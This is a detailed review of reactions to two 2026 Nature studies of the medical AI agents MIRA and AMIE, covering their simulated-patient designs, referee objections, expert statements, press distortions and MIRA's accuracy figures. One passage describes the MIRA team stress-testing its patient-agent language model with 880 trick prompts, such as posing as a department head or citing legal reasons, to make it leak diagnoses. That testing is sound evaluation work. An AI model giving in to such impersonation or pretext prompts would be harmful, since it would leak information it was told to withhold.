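# Reactions to the June 2026 Nature studies of the medical AI systems MIRA and AMIE

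## The two studies and who responded to them

MIRA and AMIE are research systems that use large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do parts of a doctor's work. The group of Jakob Kather, an oncologist and professor of clinical AI at TU Dresden, developed MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) with researchers in Heidelberg. It handles a single emergency visit, from the first question about symptoms to the decision to admit. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) manages an illness over several appointments. *Nature* published a study of each system on 17 June 2026. Both teams gave their system and a group of doctors the same simulated cases, and both reported that the system equalled or beat the doctors on the main measures. MIRA's cases came from real hospital records, but no patients took part in either test.

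Each system is built on a base model, a general language model not made specially for medicine. The researchers added scaffolding made up of instructions, tools, guideline search and extra agents, which are language models set up to carry out a task in steps. MIRA runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and AMIE on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, and newer models had surpassed all three before the studies appeared.

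### MIRA: one emergency visit inside a hospital record

MIRA works in an isolated simulation of an electronic health record (EHR), the software hospital doctors use to store patient data and order tests and drugs. It has eleven tools there, which let it take more than 85,000 possible actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). The actions are structured orders: a named blood test, a scan of a stated body region, a drug with its dose and frequency, or a surgical procedure from a catalogue. MIRA sends its requests in FHIR, a common data format for hospital software. It has to choose specific tests, whereas a chatbot can recommend "some blood tests" without naming them.

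The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) illustrates the sequence with a case of pneumonia. MIRA first questions the patient about symptoms and medical history. It then orders a set of blood tests and a CT scan of the chest, with a note to the radiologist that mentions cough, breathlessness and fever. From the record, it receives the blood values with their normal ranges and the radiologist's written report, which describes dense consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or inflammatory material) in the left upper lobe. MIRA enters pneumonia as the diagnosis, admits the patient, re-orders the drugs the patient already takes at home and adds two antibiotics with doses and instructions. It follows much the same order of steps for the other diseases, revising a written plan as findings come in. The physical examination is also simulated,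 with MIRA requesting one and receiving what a doctor previously wrote in the notes.

The team used 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from one US academic hospital. The cases cover eight diagnoses. Almost half are appendicitis (148 cases) or cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (129). The rest are 90 cases of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), 54 of diverticulitis, 52 of pancreatitis, 49 of urinary tract infection, 29 of pneumonia and 23 of pancreatic cancer.

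The team used old patient records to simulate encounters, adding a patient agent, a language model that plays the patient and answers from the real patient's notes. MIRA can get only the earliest result of each test, so that the case resembles a newly arrived, untreated patient. If MIRA orders a test that the original doctors never ran, it receives "N/A".

Doctors worked through 311 of the 574 cases with the same tools and patient agent as MIRA. These 311 cases were spread much more evenly across diagnoses than the full set. They included 43 of the 148 appendicitis cases but 21 of the 23 pancreatic cancers, according to the manuscript passages in *Peer Review File* (2026), the published exchange between the MIRA team and the journal's referees.

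Two groups of doctors took part. The first had four residents (doctors still in specialist training) and two specialists. During peer review, the team added a second group of four experienced, board-certified specialists. The team scored everyone against the diagnosis in each case's hospital record. A language model compared the answers with the recorded diagnoses, and a physician checked its results.

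MIRA reached the reference diagnosis in 87.8% of the shared cases, and the board-certified group did so in 78.1%. Most of the coverage led with this result, though accounts differ on which doctors the 78.1% refers to.

### AMIE: three visits and a stack of guidelines

AMIE divides the work between two agents because conversation requires quick replies, while planning treatment should take longer. The Google team describes this design in the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026). The Dialogue Agent talks with the patient, using a version of Gemini that the team trained further on simulated doctor–patient conversations, first by example and then with human and AI feedback on its replies. The management agent, or Mx Agent, works out what should be done and passes it to the Dialogue Agent to tell the patient.

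The Mx Agent builds a plan in three stages:

1. It writes search queries about the case and retrieves clinical guidelines whose text is close in meaning, taking the next best match from each collection in turn until it has about 256,000 tokens (word fragments), the length of several books.
2. While that search runs, it writes four draft plans without any guidelines in front of it.
3. A last pass reads the drafts together with the full text of the guidelines and merges them into one plan, with citations to the guidelines behind its items.

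The whole process takes around 80 seconds. The team limited the drafts to four because it allowed itself four parallel calls to the model and aimed for a response time of about a minute.

The team chose this arrangement using 20 practice scenarios kept separate from the main study. At the chosen size, the search found more than 90% of the guidelines listed as relevant in the scenarios. This figure is recall, the share of the reference items that a system finds. Precision is the share of the items a system returns that match the reference. A search that brings in so much text will have high recall and low precision, so the design relies on the final pass to leave out what does not apply.

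A finished plan separates what the patient can do during the chat, such as taking a temperature at home, from tests to order and from treatments, referrals and advice. The published sample is for a fictional patient with headaches and a possible pheochromocytoma, a rare hormone-producing tumour, usually of the adrenal gland. AMIE's plan calls for blood pressure readings in both arms, hormone tests on blood and urine, a CT or MRI scan if those tests suggest the tumour, and referrals to an endocrinologist and a surgeon if the tumour is confirmed. The Google team acknowledges that the plan leaves out genetic testing and does not explicitly consider whether the patient is in a hypertensive crisis, a dangerous surge in blood pressure.

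The team modeled the test on the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which medical students and licensing candidates interview a person trained to play a patient. AMIE and 21 primary care physicians handled 100 scenarios from five specialties, each spanning several visits. The patient actors answered by text chat. The scenarios followed British guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice, and the doctors could also consult a collection of guidelines. Specialist physicians then rated the plans without knowing which came from AMIE.

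They judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate at the first visit in 95% of cases and the doctors' in 72%, according to The Decoder. Google described the result more cautiously. Mike Schaekermann, the research lead, wrote on publication day that AMIE "matched clinicians in overall management reasoning" and scored significantly higher on how precise its plans were and how closely they agreed with guidelines (Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*). The team also wrote RxQA, a test of medication knowledge based on two national drug formularies (official reference books on medicines), and AMIE beat the doctors on its harder questions.

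### What the journal's press release claimed

*Nature*'s press office presented the two papers together. In Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it wrote that the systems "perform at least as well as physicians, demonstrating the potential for conversational AI tools". It did not mention simulation in that sentence. It mentioned the isolated record system, the patient agent and the "virtual clinical examination" only further down, along with both teams' statements that more work is needed.

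The MIRA team was more careful in the abstract of *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026). The abstract begins its claim that MIRA outperformed physicians with the words "In simulations on real patient cases", and ends with a call for prospective studies, which follow real patients from the start of their care instead of replaying old records. One of the journal's referees had objected to the unqualified phrase about outperforming human physicians, and wanted the abstract to state that the system had outperformed six physicians in a simulated record environment.

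Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at the University of Edinburgh, thought the press material described the findings accurately, but cautioned that "as good as physicians" holds within the particular framework each team used to evaluate its system. That seems fair. The numbers in the release are not inflated, but its summary sentence is easy to quote without the paragraphs that qualify it.

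### The referees

The first outside experts to respond were anonymous referees, who reviewed the MIRA manuscript long before publication. Three wrote reports, two more co-reviewed the manuscript, and the review covered four versions. Referee 1 began by listing seven criticisms and judging the central claims "not yet supported by the evidence presented". Referee 2 objected most to the human baseline of six doctors, four of them residents. Referee 3, a surgeon who works on AI products, commented only on the first version and found the paper useful but its conclusions overstated.

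The reports changed the study. In response the team:

- recruited the board-certified group, whose members had seven to eleven years of experience;
- added 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism to test the choice between admission and discharge, because every patient in the original set had needed admission;
- had a board-certified physician check each step at which a language model did the scoring;
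- acknowledged possible contamination, the presence of test cases, or of writing about them, in the data from which a model learned;
- gave up the system's first name, AIDOC, which a radiology company already used.

By the last round, Referees 1 and 2 had no further requests, although Referee 2 still called the reliance on old data from one hospital an inherent limitation.

These referee reports deserve more weight than most of the later commentary because the referees read several drafts, eventually had access to the code, and could ask for new experiments. But some of their harshest criticisms concern a manuscript that the team later rewrote, so a first-round objection applies to the published study only if the revision did not resolve it.

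### The Science Media Centres

Most of the criticism from named people comes from the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, which collects statements from seven people on the two *Nature* papers. The Centre is a London press office that gathers scientists' comments on new research and passes them to journalists. Its Spanish sister organisation, Science Media Centre Spain, supplied two of the seven statements and published them with three of the British ones in *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026).

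| Respondent | Post | Declared interests | Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominic Oliver | Postdoctoral researcher in psychiatry, University of Oxford | Consultancy fees from Google DeepMind, outside this work; leads a Wellcome Trust-funded study with Google DeepMind as industry partner | UK |
| Julie Jacko | Professor of health informatics and data science, University of Edinburgh | None | UK |
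| Catherine Pope | Professor of medical sociology, University of Oxford | Digital health research, including projects that involve commercial suppliers; book royalties; several advisory and trustee posts | UK and Spain |
| Midhun Parakkal Unni | Academic fellow in AI for health, University of Sheffield | Past employment at Tata Consultancy Services, HCL Technologies and Gaitq | UK and Spain |
| Wei Xing | Assistant professor of mathematical and physical sciences, University of Sheffield | None | UK and Spain |
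| Ignacio Miranda Gómez | Head of breast imaging, International Breast Cancer Centre, Barcelona | No reply to the request to declare | UK and Spain |
| Alfonso Valencia | Director of life sciences, Barcelona Supercomputing Centre | No reply to the request to declare | UK and Spain |

Only Oliver declares a tie to Google, the company behind AMIE. The tie is a study with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on conversational AI agents in psychiatry, a field close to AMIE's. This may be relevant when Oliver calls the studies "a promising and safe first step" or suggests that the same systems might do better still on newer models. The tie is hard to see in the rest of the statement, where Oliver lists three limits (no real patients, few conditions, text only) and concludes that the tools are not ready for the clinic. Xing, who declares no interests, is more critical of AMIE and asks how much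 of its advantage, if any, comes from Google's scaffolding.

All seven regard the work as a real advance, and none thinks it justifies use on patients without further study. Their concerns differ: Pope worries about how much a simulation differs from everyday care, Jacko about the scoring, and Unni and Valencia about possible contamination. Miranda is the most favourable and sees MIRA as the closest thing so far to a clinical "co-pilot".

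Valencia objected that outsiders cannot test AMIE because Google has not released it, but the wording of this objection differed even between the two centres. In the London centre's text, AMIE is therefore "not something we can ultimately rely on". The Spanish centre's English text is much milder, with AMIE's closed code "limiting the degree of trust" that its results deserve.

### How the comments travelled

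The Financial Times article *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice* quotes Pope, Jacko and Xing. All their quoted remarks appear word for word in the London collection, including Pope's phrase that simulation is "some remove from the messy, complex, human world of everyday healthcare". The article also includes Kather's comparison of AI agents to an aircraft's autopilot, which matches TU Dresden's press release word for word. Newspapers routinely and properly use such prepared statements. But The Decoder, an AI news site, then repeated the quotations and wrote that Pope and Kather had "told" the Financial Times this, which makes circulated statements look like interviews.

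Other outlets did not name the experts. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* attributes to "independent experts" the objections that guideline-based scoring favoured AMIE and that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors. Jacko had made the first point and Xing the second, but Xing was referring to blood tests, and the MIRA team reports no systematic excess of imaging. The Next Web also called the 21 primary care physicians "UK GPs". The guidelines were British, but that description of the doctors appears in neither *Nature*'s press release nor Google's statement.

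Alexander Levi, a columnist in Moscow, also discussed the test orders in the newspaper Kommersant, and based the headline on another of Xing's points. The title, *Преимущество ИИ особенно заметно в случаях с "очевидной" диагностикой* (2026), means roughly that AI's advantage is most noticeable where the diagnosis is "obvious". Levi gives appendicitis as an example and credits the point to researchers and independent experts in general. By 19 June the story had reached Bulgaria through the Financial Times, with a less cautious headline. The Financial Times had written that AI tools "match or surpass" doctors, but Fakti left out "match" and titled its article *Artificial intelligence is already surpassing doctors in diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

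An objection that appears in five outlets may therefore come from a single paragraph by one scientist, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how many people examined the studies. Unlike the Financial Times and The Next Web, The Decoder also draws on supplementary experiments in which Google's team replaced AMIE's base model with a newer one.

The other independent assessment came from Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California who writes a widely read newsletter on medicine and AI. Topol, who declares no conflict of interest, discussed both papers in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* on the day they appeared. The account is detailed but contains at least one slip, describing MIRA's mixed-seniority group as two specialists and two residents, whereas the referees counted two specialists and four residents. Topol mainly worries that close adherence to guidelines, which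 both teams present as a strength, may be a weakness in patients whose needs and fears the guidelines do not cover. Valencia raised much the same doubt that day in comments for the Spanish centre.

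## What tests with simulated patients can show

The Next Web's headline made the most common objection, that none of the patients were real. This is true of both studies, but they simulated patients differently. MIRA worked with real patients' test results and notes, and only the patients' side of the conversation was artificial. AMIE talked with human actors who played patients with scripted illnesses.

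Catherine Pope's remark to the Science Media Centre about how far the tests were from everyday care applies to both methods and does not identify a particular flaw in either design. Dominic Oliver, Midhun Parakkal Unni and the referees raised more specific objections, and the MIRA team's own data are relevant to several of them.

### The patient agent and the patient actors

MIRA's patient agent follows about a page of instructions, which Kather's team printed in full. It plays a patient in a Boston emergency department and receives the main symptom, a summary of the clinical history and a list of the drugs the patient takes at home. It has to speak like a layperson, answer closed questions without adding anything, and answer open questions in one to three sentences, so that the doctor does not get everything at once. It may not invent anything, and if the doctor asks about a symptom that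 the summary does not mention, it must deny having it.

Requiring the simulated patient to deny any symptom missing from the notes stops the model from making up symptoms, but it also turns gaps in the notes into firm denials. If the original doctor never asked about chills, or asked but didn't write down the answer, the simulated patient will deny having them.

Kather's team chose a language model over actors to play the patients because it wanted to run hundreds of cases and repeat them exactly. Referee 2 had recommended actors as a better test of history-taking. The team agreed that actors are the gold standard for that skill, but argued that they also have limits. Exam scripts are designed to vary less than real encounters, and the actors in an earlier AMIE study included medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, whose training probably taught them which details a doctor wants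 to hear.

Google's paper *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* attributes the popularity of exams with simulated patients to their reliability and their similarity to real consultations. Their reliability depends on every candidate meeting much the same patient. This is useful for comparing AMIE with doctors, but it leaves out much of the variety among real patients.

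In a statement for the Science Media Centre, Unni named the reliance on a patient agent built from a language model as a main limitation of "the papers", but this applies only to MIRA. Google's team did rerun its whole exam with AI-simulated patients, but did so to compare versions of AMIE with one another.

A strength of both designs is that the system has to find out what is wrong by asking questions. Google's team notes in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* that the diagnostic accuracy of general-purpose models falls considerably when they must collect the information themselves instead of reading a finished case description. Both tests are therefore harder than the written exam questions on which many earlier medical models did well, and Unni calls them a necessary step before any real-world trial.

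### Examination, scans and behaviour

The Next Web also wrote that there were "no physical examinations, no scans" and that both systems worked from text-only case notes. This is partly wrong. AMIE took its histories from conversations. MIRA did not examine patients or look at images itself, but it received examination findings and scan reports from the record, written by someone who had already decided what was abnormal.

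AMIE had less information during a visit because it could ask only for checks that a patient can do at home. Anything that needed a laboratory, a scanner or a hands-on examination by a doctor had to wait until after the visit.

Kather's team defends using written reports by pointing out that hospital doctors also rely on radiologists and pathologists to describe what they see. This is a good defence for scans but a weaker one for the physical examination, which emergency doctors usually do themselves. Referee 2 asked the team to state plainly that MIRA only simulates an examination, and the team changed the wording. Referee 3 questioned why this step should be simulated at all, since people will keep examining patients for the foreseeable future.

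The results suggest that the doctors behaved differently because they had to select the examination from a menu. According to figures from Kather's team, there were 36 shared cases in which MIRA requested an examination and the doctor from the board-certified group did not, and seven in which the reverse happened. Experienced specialists would be unlikely to leave that many real emergency patients unexamined, but they may have skipped a button that returned a paragraph of text.

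Kather's team mainly defends the comparison by saying that MIRA and the doctors worked under the same conditions. The doctors typed questions into a chat window and ticked boxes to order tests, while MIRA called the same functions directly. When Referee 3 said that the task suited an AI agent better than a human, the team replied that both sides had identical tools, and that it had limited MIRA to 20 turns of conversation but set no limit for the doctors. The conditions were equal in that sense, but doctors are used to working on wards rather than through a chat window.

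Text chat also removes tone of voice, behaviour and body language. Oliver told the Science Media Centre that clinical assessment depends on how patients say things as well as what they say, and that nobody yet knows how much the systems lose without this information. The loss may be greater for doctors, who have learned to use it. If so, text chat makes doctors look worse than they are, and the gap between them and the systems would narrow or reverse in person. Neither study can settle this, because the doctors could not see or hear the patients in either one.

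### Missing results and missing patients

A simulation built from old records can only return what the records contain, so it returns "N/A" for tests that the hospital never ran. In the published pneumonia example, MIRA requests many blood values and gets "N/A" for three, including C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and D-dimer, which helps doctors rule out blood clots.

Referee 1 considered it unrealistic to return "N/A" for tests that nobody had run, and proposed a "Wizard of Oz" experiment in which a clinician would play the record system, introduce delays and shortages, and supply plausible results for those tests. Kather's team said that would be a separate study and defended "N/A" as a safeguard, since the alternative in an automated simulation is to let a language model invent the missing results. One patient in the set took 26 drugs, and an invented value that ignored their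 effects could mislead every later decision. The team also likened "N/A" to a hospital machine being out of order or a blood sample being spoiled.

Returning "N/A" instead of inventing a result seems the right choice, but it still skews the simulation. A result exists because a doctor who saw the patient thought the test worth ordering, so its presence hints at what that doctor suspected. An unnecessary test is also harmless in the simulation because it returns nothing, whereas in a hospital it might return a borderline value or an incidental finding that misdirects the investigation. The rule applied to the doctors too, but it favours whoever orders more tests, and MIRA ordered more blood tests.

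The simulated patients also do not get worse while they wait. When Referee 1 complained that the environment was static, Kather's team answered that results arrive only after they are ordered and that each one takes several seconds to generate. In an emergency department the wait can last hours, and part of the doctor's job is to notice which patients are deteriorating.

Two experienced physicians also reviewed 600 candidate cases and excluded 26 because the record lacked evidence essential to the diagnosis. A typical example is a patient who arrived from another hospital with a chest X-ray that never entered the database. Fifteen of the excluded cases were cholecystitis, six pneumonia, three urinary tract infection, one pancreatitis and one appendicitis. They made up about 4% of the cases reviewed, so even if MIRA had failed on all of them, its overall accuracy would have fallen by at most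 about four points. But the six pneumonia cases were 17% of the pneumonia cases reviewed, and pneumonia was one of the hardest conditions for both MIRA and the doctors.

Referees 2 and 3 both thought the team had excluded ambiguous patients. Kather's team replied that it had removed only cases with technical gaps and had kept patients with vague complaints. This is convincing for the 26 cases, but an earlier step in the selection probably matters more. The team also left out patients whom the hospital had first admitted under a completely different diagnosis and those whose disease became apparent only later in the stay, reasoning that neither MIRA nor a doctor could fairly be expected to find a disease without the evidence for it. But this also removed many of the patients whom the real emergency doctors had misjudged at first, and a second opinion would be most useful for those patients.

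Every patient in the remaining set had one of eight diseases. MIRA did not know the list and could name any diagnosis. But the set included no one whose diagnosis was outside the list, and no one with a stomach ache that would pass by itself. Oliver pointed out that neither study can show how the systems would handle people whose problems do not fit the chosen conditions. Referee 1 added that emergency patients often have several illnesses at once. Kather's team had a better answer to this point, because the simulated patients kept the other illnesses and drugs of the real ones. In one case, MIRA also treated a dangerously high potassium level in a patient with diabetes. But the team did not use MIRA's handling of such additional illnesses as a main measure of the study.

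The database has no detailed notes on people who went home from the emergency department, so the team had to write 80 extra cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. Kather's team reports that MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. This caution is somewhat reassuring, but the cases are variants of only 20 templates, and every patient has one of two known diseases.

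### The perfect historian

Referee 2's main objection remained after the first revision. A doctor writes a discharge summary as a coherent story, already knowing the outcome. A patient agent built on it therefore acts as what the referee called "a perfect historian", presenting symptoms more clearly and logically than a sick person would. The original doctor has already done some of the work of sorting relevant from irrelevant complaints, which may inflate MIRA's accuracy.

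Oliver said that real patients may not recognise which symptoms are important, may struggle to describe them, or may not realise that something they have noticed is a symptom. In both studies, the simulated patients worked from written information that already included the relevant facts.

In a long reply, Kather's team first argued that the simulated patient sees only the history of the present illness, not the whole discharge summary, and reveals it only in response to questions. This limits the information available but does not remove the hindsight. According to the simulated patient's instructions, the history may include events from later in the hospital stay, which it should not reveal. So at least some of the histories were written by doctors who already knew what had happened next.

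The team then checked whether the simulated patient gives away the diagnosis. It audited 933 conversations, covering the 311 shared cases once with MIRA and once with each of the two groups of doctors. The simulated patient never disclosed a diagnosis or diagnostic conclusion that a patient would not know on arrival, which puts the true rate of leaks below about 0.4%. The team also tried to trick it with 11 kinds of prompt in each of 80 cases, and none of the 880 attempts caused a leak. In some prompts the team posed as the head of department or cited legal reasons, and in one it asked for the possible diseases in a rhyme.

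This settles the most basic worry, that MIRA scored well because the simulated patient told it the answer. Pancreatic cancer is a partial exception. The team separately counted conversations in which the simulated patient mentioned tests from before the emergency visit, and did not treat these mentions as leaks because a real patient would know about the tests. They occurred in 31 of the 933 conversations, including 14 of the 63 about pancreatic cancer. Under the trick prompts, 9 of the 10 pancreatic cancer patients mentioned earlier tests. Many of these patients had come to the hospital with a scan or biopsy report from elsewhere, so their histories are realistic, but a diagnosis is much easier to make when another hospital has already found a mass.

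The team also tested consistency by rewording 622 questions from the recorded conversations and putting them to a fresh copy of the patient agent, given the same preceding conversation. A physician judged the old and new answers compatible in 99.4% of pairs, and about 99% of the answers that could be judged against the written history agreed with it. This consistency is useful in a benchmark because MIRA and the doctors face the same patient however they phrase a question. It does not answer Referee 2's objection, since a person whose answers stayed this consistent however the questions were worded would be very good at giving a medical history.

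The team tried to measure coherence most directly in 80 dialogues with MIRA, ten for each diagnosis. Software split the patient's side into 1,344 statements, and a language model and a physician each marked the ones that helped establish the diagnosis. They marked between 22% and 43%, depending on the disease and the judge. In appendicitis, all the relevant statements had appeared by the middle of the conversation, while in pancreatitis, diverticulitis and pulmonary embolism they continued to the end. The simulated patient evidently does not give all the typical details of a disease in its first reply.

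But these percentages can't be compared with a figure for real emergency patients. Kather's team calls the analysis exploratory and acknowledged during peer review that nobody has an accepted measure of how clear or orderly such patients are. The remaining statements also may not be the kind of noise that Referee 2 had in mind. Under the labelling rules, "thank you, doctor" and a remark about the patient's job count as irrelevant to the diagnosis. Such remarks lengthen a conversation but don't make it harder to interpret, the way a wrong date or a forgotten symptom would.

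The team also argued that if the simulated patients were too clear, this helped MIRA and the doctors equally. That argument supports the comparison more than the accuracy figures, which could still be too high for both. It also assumes that confused patients would slow MIRA and experienced doctors to the same degree. Emergency doctors deal with confused patients every day, and the study has no data on how MIRA would perform with them.

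### Anxious, mistaken and French-speaking patients

At Referee 2's request, the team also made the simulated patients more difficult. It added one instruction at a time to the patient agent and reran the same 80 cases, ten for each disease, under six variations. The results are in Kather's supplementary tables.

| Change to the patient | Diagnoses correct | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
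|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | – | – |
| Very anxious about a fatal diagnosis | 92% | 4 | 3 |
| Speaks only German | 89% | 7 | 3 |
| Speaks only French | 88% | 6 | 1 |
| Talks about a friend with similar symptoms who had cancer | 88% | 7 | 2 |
| Insists on being completely healthy | 86% | 8 | 2 |
| Sex changed | 84% | 9 | 1 |

MIRA's accuracy fell under all six variations in this experiment. Across them, 41 answers went from right to wrong and 12 went from wrong to right. During the review, Kather's team cited the experiment as its most important answer to the perfect-historian objection and reported no loss of performance, but the table does not support so strong a statement. None of the six drops is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but 80 cases are too few to rule out a meaningful effect. For the patient who insists on being healthy, the 95% confidence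 interval runs from no change to a loss of 15 percentage points. Part of the decline may be chance, because the starting accuracy of 94% was well above the 87.8% that MIRA reached on the shared cases. MIRA seems to cope reasonably well with these patients, though probably somewhat worse than with calm, English-speaking ones.

The variations also don't test what Oliver and Referee 2 described. The added instructions change the patient's mood, language, beliefs or sex, but an anxious patient who fears cancer still reports every symptom in the notes when asked, and so does a patient who speaks French or claims to feel fine. None of the instructions makes the patient forget when the pain began, confuse two drugs or leave out a symptom that seemed too trivial to mention.

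The ten doctors' impressions do not help either, because nobody collected them systematically. Referee 1 asked for a survey in which the doctors would rate the realism of the dialogue and the tools from 1 to 10. Kather's team declined, saying the doctors' memories would no longer be reliable. It argued that the simulation had "strong implicit validation" because the doctors had completed the cases. That is weak evidence at best, since people can finish a task that feels nothing like their work. The team listed the missing survey among the study's limitations.

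Referee 2 eventually accepted that the checks were thorough but maintained that only a prospective trial could remove the underlying limit. Kather's team agrees that the definitive test would be a prospective trial or a study with trained patient actors. Unni went further and told the Science Media Centre that large-scale testing in the real world is "an absolute necessity" before anyone claims that such systems are useful in the clinic, because models can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data. In the meantime, other researchers could run a cheaper experiment with MIRA's open code, giving the patient agent a poor memory or a habit of contradicting itself and measuring how much worse MIRA and a group of doctors each perform.

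## How far MIRA's diagnostic lead over doctors holds

MIRA and the doctors worked under the same artificial conditions, so the simulation's flaws cast more doubt on their accuracy scores than on the gap between the two. But critics have questioned the gap too, asking whether the doctors were a fair match, whether MIRA won mainly on easy diagnoses and whether it won by ordering more tests. The supplementary tables from Kather's team are detailed enough for readers to check much of this.

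### The published figures

The Decoder reports four accuracy figures for the study and assigns each to the right group.

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | All 574 | 88.9% |
| MIRA | 311 shared cases | 87.8% |
| Board-certified group (four specialists) | The same 311 | 78.1% |
| Mixed-seniority group (four residents, two specialists) | The same 311 | 71.1% |

Only the last three figures can be compared, because no doctor in the study worked through the other 263 cases. The last figure may be slightly too low. According to Kather's tables, only MIRA was right in 64 of the shared cases, and only the mixed-seniority doctor was right in 14. Since MIRA was right in 273 of the shared cases, the doctors must have been right in 223 (273 − 64 + 14), or 71.7%. The two-case difference does not affect the argument.

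*Nature*'s press release, as published by Nature Asia, compared MIRA's 87.8% with "78.1% from a panel of six physicians across specialities". The 78.1% was the score of the four specialists, and the six physicians were the mixed-seniority group. The release also mentions more than 500 cases but not the 311, so a reader would assume that the doctors had worked through all 500-plus.

The Financial Times also credited the 78.1% to "a panel of six physicians across specialities", so it probably took the error from the release. The version on its Chinese site gives MIRA's accuracy as 87.1%, which matches none of the published figures and looks like a typo.

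The misprint is harmless, but the wrong attribution understates MIRA's lead over the six doctors, which was 16 or 17 points, not 10. It also hides the more important result, that MIRA beat a group made up entirely of experienced specialists by 10 points. A reader who knew that four of the six doctors were residents might dismiss the 10-point lead, even though the group it was measured against included no residents.

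### The comparison doctors

The first version of the study compared MIRA only with the mixed-seniority group, which the manuscript called a "particularly challenging comparative standard". All three referees disagreed, according to the review file published with Kather's paper. Referee 1 pointed out that none of the six doctors was a board-certified emergency physician. Referee 2 thought that experienced emergency physicians or general internists would normally handle such cases, and that residents' performance was bound to vary. Referee 3 called the doctors' qualifications "unknown or questionable" and noted that some of the residents were very new to the job.

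Kather's team replied that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine. Residents a few years into their training see most emergency patients there, supervised by specialists in internal medicine, surgery or anaesthesiology. By this account, the six doctors were a fairly typical German emergency team. Kather's team still recruited the four specialists and had them work through all 311 cases, without telling them which diseases it had selected.

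"Board-certified" therefore means that the four doctors are certified in another field and have experience running emergency care. Referee 1 had asked for certified emergency physicians, who exist in the United States, where all the patients were treated. The team could not recruit such doctors in Germany because of how the German system works, but it could have looked abroad. The referees accepted the new group, which is clearly a better benchmark than the first. But the study has no data on how doctors trained specifically in emergency medicine would have done.

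The specialists solved 20 more of the same cases than the mixed-seniority group, which cut MIRA's lead from 16 points to just under 10. Since more experienced doctors narrowed the gap that much, more specialised ones might well narrow it further. But a German patient is more likely to see a resident first, and for that patient the larger gap may be the relevant one.

MIRA's lead over the specialists is unlikely to be an accident of which cases the team picked. MIRA and the specialist were both right in 225 cases and both wrong in 20. In the other 66, MIRA alone was right in 48 and the specialist alone in 18. Kather's team used McNemar's test, which is based only on these split cases. If MIRA and the specialists were equally accurate, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 3 times in 10,000. A rough 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 5 to 15 percentage points.

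That interval accounts for chance in which cases were chosen, but not in which doctors took part. Only one doctor from each group saw each case, so each of the four specialists handled about 78 cases if they divided the work evenly. If one of them had scored 20 points below the others, the group's result would have dropped by five points, or half of MIRA's lead. Kather's team defended this by saying that one doctor usually decides in an emergency department, and that pooling several doctors' answers would be unrealistic. That is true, but the team could have measured how much specialists differ by giving some cases to two of them without pooling their answers.

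### "Obvious" diagnoses

Xing argued that MIRA's lead over doctors comes mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). MIRA and the doctors both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, where, Xing wrote, "the gap between them was smallest". Levi's headline about "obvious" diagnoses is based on the same argument.

This objection is important because a system that excels only when a scan or a blood test settles the diagnosis would add little to what doctors can already do. The table below shows the number of correct diagnoses for each disease, with the largest lead over the specialists at the top.

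| Disease | Shared cases | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed-seniority group | MIRA's lead over the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 26 | 20 | 15 | 14 | 19 points |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 40 | 33 | 26 | 17 points |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 34 | 27 | 27 | 16 points |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 43 | 38 | 35 | 12 points |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 39 | 36 | 34 | 7 points |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 38 | 36 | 31 | 4 points |
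| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 41 | 40 | 39 | 2 points |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 0 points |
| All | 311 | 273 | 243 | 223 | 10 points |

The leads come directly from Kather's tables of split cases. Calculating the totals also requires the number of cases both sides got right, which can be worked out from the patient numbers in the team's guideline tables. The totals add up to the published 87.8% and 78.1%.

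Xing is right that pneumonia and urinary tract infections were among the hardest diseases for everyone, but MIRA's lead over the specialists was also among its largest there. Overall, MIRA correctly diagnosed 30 more cases than the specialists. Appendicitis and pancreatitis together accounted for 12 of those, and pneumonia and urinary tract infections accounted for another 12, from fewer patients. The smallest gaps were in pancreatic cancer and pulmonary embolism. A CT scan usually confirms or rules out pulmonary embolism, so by Xing's reasoning MIRA should have had a large lead there.

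Xing may have been referring to the paired odds ratios, which divide the number of cases only MIRA got right by the number only the doctor got right. In appendicitis the split was five to none, making the ratio infinite, and in pancreatitis it was eight to one. In urinary tract infections it was 11 to 4, a ratio of only 2.75, although MIRA's net gain of seven cases was the same as in pancreatitis. The ratio reflects how rarely MIRA lost to the doctor, but it doesn't measure how much each condition added to MIRA's lead.

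Xing's argument also fits the mixed-seniority group better. MIRA's net gain over those six doctors was 50 cases, including 22 in appendicitis and pancreatitis (14 in pancreatitis alone) and 13 in pneumonia and urinary tract infections. But even here, the gaps were smallest in pulmonary embolism and pancreatic cancer.

Easy cases raise MIRA's overall accuracy. MIRA was right in about 510 of the 574 cases, or 88.9%. The Decoder reports that its accuracy in appendicitis was 98.6%, or 146 of 148 cases. Without appendicitis, its accuracy falls to about 85%, or 364 of 426 cases. About a quarter of all the cases were appendicitis, so a hospital with a smaller share of such patients should expect lower accuracy.

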